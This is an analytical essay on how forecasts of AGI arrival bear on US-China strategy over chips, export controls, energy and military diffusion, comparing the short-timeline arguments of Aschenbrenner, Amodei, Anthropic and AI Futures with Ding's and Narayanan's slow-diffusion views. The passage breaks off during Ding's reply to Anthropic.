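# How AI timelines change strategy on compute, energy and national security

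## What AI timelines are and why strategy depends on them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The most informative timelines give probabilities for different dates, such as a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035, rather than a single year. Forecasters most often try to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They define AGI in different ways, however, and the differences can move a forecast by decades. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual field.

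For a long time mostly AI researchers cared about timelines, but governments now have reason to care too. The United States and China both treat advanced AI as a source of economic and military power, and their tools for influencing who gets it first are slow. A government can use export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. It can also subsidise chip factories or make it easier to build power plants. Each measure has a lead time, the years between the decision and its first effect, and some lose their effect as rivals adapt. Whether a measure is worthwhile therefore depends on what AI can do during the years in which it works. Anyone who recommends a ten-year factory programme, or a chip ban that will hold for three years, is making an assumption, stated or not, about when AGI will arrive.

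### What AI development runs on

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that processes enormous amounts of text, code and other data and adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes three uses that compete for a leading AI company's chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Gan's economic model assumes a starting split of 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. These shares are not measured, but there is evidence of the competition itself. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its compute "a single,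 fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

So far, AI models have improved at fairly predictable rates as their size, training data and compute have grown. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws. If they continue to hold, whoever controls the most chips has a good chance of building the strongest models.

Very few firms can make those chips. Factories use light to print circuits on silicon, a process called lithography, and the most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs in California. This concentration makes export controls effective. A country that cannot buy EUV machines has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make advanced chips only with more steps and more waste.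 Data centres house tens of thousands of the finished chips and need electricity around the clock to run and cool them. Training a new model takes months, while building a chip factory or a large power plant takes years.

The United States and China dominate because they hold most of these inputs. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and China had 15%. The gap in chips was wider than the gap in notable models, so compute alone does not determine who builds them. Talent is more evenly spread. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Money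 comes mainly from companies. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. In China the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it.

Segal expects other countries to fall further behind if AI begins to do AI research. That research would produce better AI, which would then do the research faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Several of the shortest timelines depend on it.

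### What the current forecasts date

Much of the recent evidence for short timelines comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a set chance of completing, usually 50%. Task length here means how long human experts take, and researchers calculate the horizon by estimating how a model's chance of success changes with that time across many tasks (foxphilip, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

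A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. At that pace a 27-hour horizon would reach a working year, some 2,000 hours, in about 22 months, or around September 2028. This extrapolates a trend and does not predict when AGI will arrive. A model with such a horizon would still fail half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly software with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* places the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier, and leaves open whether progress on other work has sped up as much. METR's own results on judgment are consistent with this. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

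Measurement errors matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With doublings this fast, an error that large shifts a projected date by only about four months.

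The shortest of the prominent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes no large deliberate slowdown in development, although the forecasters argue for one.

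Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg's "full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including inventing scientific theories. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI.

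*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives far later dates. In April and May, the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. It asked when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

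Legg's 65% and the experts' 2050 can both be right. AI could do a typical person's desk work in 2027 and still, twenty years later, perform worse than the top tenth of specialists in some occupation. Because the experts' question covers every occupation, a single exception is enough to delay the date. Wording also made a large difference in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116.

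Differences in definition do not fully explain why forecasts differ. Top-Expert-Dominating AI closely resembles the institute's milestone but sets a higher bar, because it compares AI with top experts. Yet AI Futures thinks it may well exist before 2028, about twenty years earlier than the median expert expects the institute's milestone. Some of that gap may come from timing, since the institute finished polling months before METR published its November findings. The rest comes from disagreement about whether present methods can reach that level with more compute and data, and how much faster progress will become once AI does the research.

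### How forecasters reach their dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) reviews the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review describes four main methods.

- Surveys collect the judgment of people who know the technology, but answers swing with the phrasing of the question. One analysis of old predictions found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks, though it drew on little data.
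- Prediction platforms pool many forecasters and react quickly to news. On Metaculus the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A platform needs an event that it can verify, however, and a narrower event usually comes sooner.
- Compute-based models estimate how much computing AGI needs, often by comparison with the human brain, and project when developers will have it. The best-known one gave a median around 2050 when Ajeya Cotra published it in 2020. Reruns with newer data give dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so modest changes in the inputs can move the answer by decades.
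- Trend extrapolation extends measured lines such as METR's. It cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and the tests underneath it degrade as models approach full marks or meet the questions in their training data.

None of these methods has a track record on AGI itself, so Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as a weak signal. They rate the growth of compute, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as strong signals.

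Shorter-range forecasts do have a track record, and it is mixed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it: what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. The AI Futures scenario was also too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. On this record, 2047 looks late and 2027 somewhat early, although skill at forecasting over eighteen months may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

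Forecasts of short timelines also change a lot. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved an AGI estimate later, from about 2027 to about 2030. By April 2026 the trend had reversed, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

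The November forecast was based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. AI Futures translates this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

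They then tried several methods, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on information from Anthropic: METR's estimate for the company, the company's own graph of automated tasks, and staff reports of how much AI helps them. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. These results justify putting real probability on 2027 and 2028, but not adopting a plan that works only if the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in those years.

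### Three dates: effect, expiry and arrival

Planners cannot wait for forecasters to agree, but they can work out which AI arrival dates would make a measure useful by comparing three dates. The effect date is when the measure starts to work. The expiry date is when rivals have found a way around it. They might replace foreign chips and machines with their own (indigenization), train a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities (distillation), or build the same thing themselves. The arrival date is when AI reaches the level the measure is meant to address. A measure matters to the contest only if that level of AI arrives after the measure takes effect and before it expires.

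If a government orders a power plant for AI data centres in January 2027 and the plant takes six years to build, it will deliver electricity from January 2033. A rival that notices and orders an equal plant in January 2029 will have it running in January 2035.

If AI arrives in mid-2028, the plant is still under construction, and the money would have been better spent on something that was ready sooner. If it arrives in mid-2033, the plant has been running for six months and the rival's has not started, so the country has extra power at the right time, though a nine-month construction delay would have removed that advantage. If it arrives in 2040, the plant has been running for seven years and the rival's for five, so the country has the electricity but no longer has a lead. In all three cases the plant still ends up powering homes and factories, and a government might want it for that reason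 alone.

Nobody knows the arrival date, so a planner has to work with probabilities. The chance that a measure matters is the chance that arrival falls between the date it takes effect and the date it expires. Suppose a forecast puts 45% on arrival before 2033, 10% on 2033 and 2034, and 45% on later years or never. The plant then has only a 10% chance of giving a lead, even though the median arrival date falls inside its two-year window. If builders could finish in four years instead of six, and 15 of the 45 percentage points before 2033 fell in 2031 and 2032, the chance would rise to 25%, provided the rival still needed until 2035. In this example, cutting the lead time by two years helps more than doubling the size of the plant.

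Strategy also depends on which event counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, takes time; American factories needed decades to gain much from electricity. A measure to keep a rival from building the first AGI has to work before the capability exists, while a plant that will run AI for millions of offices only has to be ready for deployment. The same plant could be years too late for the first purpose and on time for the second. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would come too late.

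## The case that the next few years decide the contest

Some people who expect AGI within a few years conclude that the country ahead when it arrives will stay ahead, possibly for good. They think AI that can do AI research will soon produce superintelligence, and that the first country with superintelligence will outmatch all others in weapons, industry and science. On this view, a lead in 2028 matters far more than one in 2038, and the United States should favour the policies that protect its position soonest, above all controls on chips.

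### From a forecast to a strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI around 2027, made the military case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that once AI can do research, a country with enough chips could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers around the clock, and might get through a century of military invention in less than ten years. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

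Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could defeat even a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, a lead of months might be enough. But the Gulf War comparison is weakened by the fact that the coalition's aircraft and munitions were already in service, while newly invented weapons would still have to be built and deployed. Aschenbrenner answers that AI will also automate factories, which makes his argument depend on a second forecast.

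In this account, a lead also matters for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous point to check that it can control its systems, which a country two months ahead would not dare to do. Aschenbrenner did not expect a lack of chips to hold China back for long. He considered the chips China could already make good enough, and he thought the largest data centres would run short of electricity before they ran short of chips. China adds electricity much faster than the United States. He worried most about theft of algorithms and finished models, so his most urgent demand was tighter security at American AI companies.

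In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that chip controls had failed. Some commentators had drawn that conclusion after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost. Amodei replied that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He added that its savings were no larger than the usual trend, since the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He argued that companies spend such savings on stronger models, so cheaper training does not lead them to buy fewer chips.

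Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei thought they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI, but he said it was unclear whether the lead would last. He was more confident that export controls could work at this scale, because smugglers can hide a trade worth $1 billion but would struggle to hide one worth $10 billion or $100 billion.

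### How the argument entered US policy

American chip controls did not at first depend on a date for AGI. The Biden administration announced them on 7 October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They stopped designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the think tank CSIS, called them a landmark in US-China relations. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the historian Chris Miller attributes the controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. The council was betting on scaling laws, and it could be right whether AGI came in 2027 or 2047.

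According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular together among policymakers after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent ("short timelines"), that it would arrive suddenly ("fast takeoff"), and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance ("decisive strategic advantage"). The case that the next few years are decisive needs all three. If AGI is near but improves slowly, a country that is six months behind stays six months behind, which it can tolerate. If takeoff is fast but decades away, today's lead may disappear before then. And if AGI brings neither military nor economic dominance, coming second is commercially disappointing but not a national emergency.

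By January 2025 all three were part of the case for new rules. In an op-ed that month, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027. They urged the incoming administration to ensure that the United States and its allies built it first. On 13 January the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips freely, China and other rivals could buy almost none, and most countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. *America's plan to control global AI*, published in the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, quoted an official who put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and said that "every minute counts".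 Farrell, who doubts that AGI is near, saw the rule as a bet on both scaling and AGI. He granted that if AGI was close, the controls would not have to be perfect, because the United States would only have to stay ahead for a short time.

The Trump administration still described AI as a race but changed the policy. It repealed the diffusion rule in May 2025, and in December it said it would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. Some of its officials had rejected the forecast of imminent AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Selling chips to China serves that goal, but someone who expects AGI in two years would see the same sales as helping a rival when it matters most.

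Brookings defended the looser policy in February 2026 by arguing that AI progress had levelled off. METR's November measurements show that it had not. But Brookings is right that if superintelligence is not near, the case for the strictest possible controls is much weaker, because they cost American firms sales in the world's largest chip market and leave that market to Chinese suppliers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts" but agrees that much of chip policy depends on whether superintelligence is imminent.

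Aschenbrenner, Nvidia and AMD all take positions that fit their commercial interests, which complicates the debate. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that it now manages over $1.5 billion. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, calls export controls misguided. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, accepts controls on the most advanced chips but sees an opportunity to spread American technology abroad, as she said at an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

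### Why five times the chips gives a lead of months

*Why America Wins* (AI Futures Project, 2025) starts from the same split of advanced AI chips that Segal reports, 75% American and 15% Chinese, and projects that it will hold through 2027 despite continued smuggling and more Chinese production. Export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies than it would otherwise have been, and those companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones.

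AI Futures predicted an American lead of only three to six months, despite a fivefold advantage in compute. The lead depends on how much compute a single project can use, and American chips are scattered among many firms. Google had about 15% of the world's compute, not all of it for AI, and OpenAI had 5% to 10%. AI Futures assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026 and put two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world's total, into one national project. The leading American company would have 15% to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

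*Why America Wins* does not show how to turn that ratio into months, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. If each project's compute grows fourfold a year, a project with half its rival's compute needs six months to reach the rival's present level, and one with two-thirds needs three and a half months. At that growth rate, the full fivefold advantage would give the United States a lead of about 14 months if the two countries each pooled all their chips.

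The same calculation predicts too large a lead when applied to real companies. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, a fifteenth of Google's share, which would put it almost two years behind Google. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's model performed nearly as well as American models only seven to ten months older. Comparing companies' total compute exaggerates the gap, because a firm uses only some of its chips to develop its best model. Even allowing for that, something besides compute was helping DeepSeek keep up.

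AI Futures gives three reasons for thinking that talent will not decide the contest. First, companies learn from each other's published papers and from using each other's models, and they hire each other's researchers, so neither the United States nor China can keep better algorithms to itself for long. Second, any gap in algorithms probably favours the United States. Third, researchers need compute to test their ideas. To illustrate this limit, AI Futures modelled a workforce 1,000 times larger than today's in which every AI worker is as good as the best human researchers, and found that progress sped up only 25 times. It concluded that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make almost no difference.

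That conclusion does not follow from the model for the years before AI does the research. In the model, a thousandfold increase in talent (about ten doublings) speeds up progress 25-fold (a little under five doublings). If each doubling of talent helped equally, twice the talent would make progress about 40% faster, and four times the talent about 90% faster. The effect of numbers alone is probably smaller, since AI Futures also assumed exceptionally good workers, but it could still matter in a contest where the lead is a few months. The argument is much stronger once AI does most of the research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run then depends on its chips, and human numbers matter little.

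AI Futures expects rapid improvement in AI in 2027 and 2028, but agrees that China "will be in a strong position" if it does not come until the 2030s. By then, China may make large numbers of its own chips. How strong its position in chips would be depends on policy. AI Futures expected the American lead to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if export controls were enforced as weakly as in 2025, but thought it could last until 2035 and beyond if enforcement were strict and also covered chipmaking equipment. China also has a big advantage in energy, for which AI Futures offers no similar remedy, though it does not expect energy to be a serious obstacle for the United States by 2028.

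### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), the fullest recent version of the case, describes two possible worlds in 2028, the year by which the company expects "transformative" AI, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for the technology. In the second, Chinese companies are a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces and by selling cheaper systems abroad.

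Anthropic thinks that choices made in 2026 will largely determine which of these comes about. It expects AI progress to accelerate, and it sees 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity" because American firms have the best models, the most chips and the most money. It attributes China's closeness to talent and two workarounds. Chinese companies get American chips by smuggling them or by renting them in foreign data centres, which the controls do not cover. They also use distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic wants the US government to close both routes and to promote exports of American AI.

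It describes the competition as having four fronts:

- intelligence, or which countries build the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or which countries put AI to best use in business and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the world economy runs on;
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable as AI changes their economies.

Anthropic ranks model intelligence first but warns that a country with slightly weaker models could win by using them better. It also objects to the word "race", because there is no finish line at which one side wins. This makes its case more careful than Aschenbrenner's but also leaves it more to prove, because without a finish line, being ahead in 2028 has no special importance unless it helps a country get further ahead.

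Anthropic argues that a lead in compute becomes a lead in algorithms and then a lasting lead in AI. More compute allows more experiments, and more experiments turn up better algorithms, which make each chip more productive. As AI models take over the research, they use the same chips to design their successors, and the cycle speeds up. Several Chinese executives have said that a shortage of compute is holding them back, which supports the first step of this argument. The later steps depend on keeping the discoveries secret. If algorithms leak as readily as AI Futures thinks, American experiments will improve Chinese models too, and the advantage in chips will persist but not compound. Aschenbrenner's emphasis on security looks well judged here, since a leading company's research also helps its rival if the company cannot keep its methods secret.

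Anthropic gives no calculation for its estimate of a 12 to 24 month lead, but it cites an estimate that with stronger restrictions the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under AI Futures' assumptions about pooling compute, that would give the leading American project 3.3 to 4.4 times the compute of a Chinese national project. If compute grows fourfold a year, this is a lead of 10 to 13 months, which barely reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range. A longer lead would require China not to pool its chips, or the algorithmic advantage to build up as Anthropic expects. So far, China has not pooled its chips. Transformer found in 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise compute, and that its main AI plan did not mention AGI.

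Anthropic sells frontier AI, so it has an interest in these policies. Restrictions on Chinese companies would weaken its competitors, and action against distillation would protect its own models from copying. But it has also given up some business for the same cause. Tarun Chhabra, who advised the Biden White House on technology and now leads Anthropic's national security work, told the Senate that the company refuses to serve firms majority-owned from China, wherever they are (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). There is also evidence for the chip gap from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's AI compute. It is much less certain how long a lead better enforcement would bring.

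### Which premises depend on the date

The view needs four things to be true, and a later arrival would affect them differently.

| Premise | What the view needs | If AGI arrives in the mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | AGI by about 2028, while the American lead in chips is large | Fails |
| Compute as the bottleneck | Chips decide who builds the best AI, and China cannot get enough | Chips may still decide, but China may make its own and have more electricity to run them |
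| Quick military use | Armies can turn a better model into an advantage before the rival catches up | Depends mainly on how armies work, though both sides have longer to prepare |
| A lead that compounds | AI speeds up AI research, and the leader keeps the gains | Can still be true, but favours whoever leads in the 2030s |

How much a lead compounds depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research, which is separate from when it starts. AGI could arrive in 2027 and improve slowly, or arrive in 2040 and improve very fast. In the second case, a small lead would decide everything, as Aschenbrenner argues, but around 2040 rather than in this decade. A government that expected this would want to be strong in 2040, and might prefer power plants and chip factories to controls that expire in the early 2030s.

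The claim that militaries could use new AI quickly is easiest to defend for software. Anthropic says that a government could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years", and cites its Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and link them into an attack by itself. With the model's help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. An intelligence agency could use the same capability to attack. People who hold this view recognise that the case is weaker for ships and missiles. Chhabra told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence base is more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity over 200 times as large, so China may be better placed to exploit powerful AI. An early American lead would therefore be worth most in cyber operations and least in shipbuilding. Jeffrey Ding, a political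 scientist who studies how great powers rise, doubts that being first with a technology decides such contests at all.

The view can justify some action even if its four premises are not all likely. AI Futures estimates that properly enforcing the existing chip rules would cost a few hundred million dollars, compared with about $200 million a year for the whole agency that enforces them. Someone who gives early arrival a one-in-five chance could reasonably pay that to protect against a permanent loss of power. The same reasoning does not automatically justify banning every chip sale to China, which would cost American companies far more and give China more reason to replace them. It also does not determine how fast American companies should develop AI. AI Futures would be happiest if both countries stopped racing and agreed on a framework for AI development, even though it expects the United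 States to win.

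## The case that the contest will last decades

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that the country that gains most from a major technology is usually the one that spreads it most widely, and that spreading it takes decades. If AI follows the same pattern, reaching AGI first in 2028 will matter much less than how many firms, factories and army units can use AI well by 2050. Chip controls would then be worth less than they seem now, and training many engineers would be worth more.

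This view is mainly a forecast that AI will diffuse slowly. Some who hold it also expect AGI to arrive late, but the argument can work even if AI improves very quickly.

### How electricity changed armies

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving for a long time, have uses in almost every industry, and bring their full benefits only after people change other things to fit them. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's 2024 review for the International Monetary Fund, contrasts Ding's theory with an older one, in which nations rise by dominating a few leading industries. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding applies his theory even to the Industrial Revolution, attributing Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands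 to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole British economy.

Ding and Dafoe applied the theory to war in *Engines of power* (2023). (Allan Dafoe works at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI.) Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio, and systems for aiming and firing guns. It did not produce the terrible new weapons that many people expected in the late nineteenth century, including rays that would destroy whole armies. Some of its largest effects were in intelligence. During the First World War, the British tracked German submarines by their radio traffic and broke Germany's diplomatic codes.

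Even these uses took a long time to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The Royal Navy equipped its fleet with radio in 1900 and had a patchy worldwide network by 1914. Aircraft radios worked badly in the First World War, and Germany did not fit a complete set of equipment across its air force until 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration. Engineering problems caused only part of the delay. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard their own ships. Armies also struggled to keep electricians. A US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

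Electricity also changed war indirectly, through factories. American manufacturers did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, some four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. In the Second World War they built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Ding and Dafoe argue from the history of Britain and Russia that a general-purpose technology can widen the gap between leading armies and weaker ones. Some other scholars expect civilian technologies such as AI to spread quickly from the leading armies to the weaker ones. Russia had advanced electric mines and in 1904 pioneered the jamming of enemy radio, but it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could follow Russian marching orders and captured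 100,000 men.

Russia did much better with submarines, which need only a small group of specialists. In the Baltic, its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there during the war. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general backwardness does not explain Russia's failure with electricity, and that an army needs a strong civilian industry to electrify. Their evidence comes from one technology, as they acknowledge. The comparison with submarines also cannot fully separate the effects of a weak electrical industry from those of poverty, because poverty was one reason Russia had so few electricians.

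Submarines spread quickly. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Some uses of AI resemble submarines more than electricity. An intelligence agency, for example, needs only a small team to run a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Ding's history gives little reason to expect decades of delay in such uses, but much better reason to expect delay in logistics, communications and intelligence, where thousands of units have to change how they work. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more in those areas than in weapons.

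If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main effects on armies might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe qualify that date because AI, unlike electricity, can act autonomously. They also cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

### AI as a normal technology

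Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), based on how people use AI today. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through the same slow process as earlier powerful technologies, such as electricity.

Narayanan described that process in a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). First, researchers improve the models. Companies then build products with them, such as coding agents, and early users learn to work with the products. Last, whole firms, professions and legal systems reorganise. Narayanan expects this final stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software. Factories adopted electricity in a similar way. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left the rest of the factory alone, which did not work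 well. They needed about 40 years to learn to put power wherever the work was and to arrange the building around an assembly line.

Programmers adopted AI early, so their experience is a useful test. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI has made the building much faster, but Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. If AI eliminated that third and the rest stayed the same, a team would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast.

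The calculation assumes that people keep doing the other two-thirds. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks could also interview customers and test the product. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the AI system, in regulation and in the need for someone to be accountable, and that societies should choose to keep some of them. Their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology calls the framework "as much a prescription as a prediction". That weakens it as a forecast of competition between hostile states, because a government that fears losing may abandon limits it would otherwise keep.

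Unreliability also slows adoption. If an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks, a firm can hand those tasks over as long as they are always the same ones, but if the agent might fail at any task, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

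Narayanan therefore rejects the idea of a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Narayanan argues that present models could transform the economy once people have dealt with reliability, regulation and fitting AI into existing systems. A country that dealt with those problems well could reach AGI second without serious loss.

### Ding's reply to Anthropic

In May 2026 Ding responded to Anthropic's paper on 2028 in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven of the company's assumptions, starting with its date for transformative AI, which had moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028 in sixteen months. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him the whole time that AGI is two years away.

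He is right that the date moved, and a forecast that always stays two years ahead should lose credibility. But METR's time horizons show that AI improved very quickly over roughly the same period, so a slip of a year or two is poor evidence that the date will keep moving back.

Ding's objection about diffusion is stronger. He found slow diffusion in more than ten general-purpose technologies. He also notes that Anthropic's evidence for fielding new military AI within weeks comes from weapons development in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Updating a drone's software in weeks also doesn't show that an army can reorganise that quickly.

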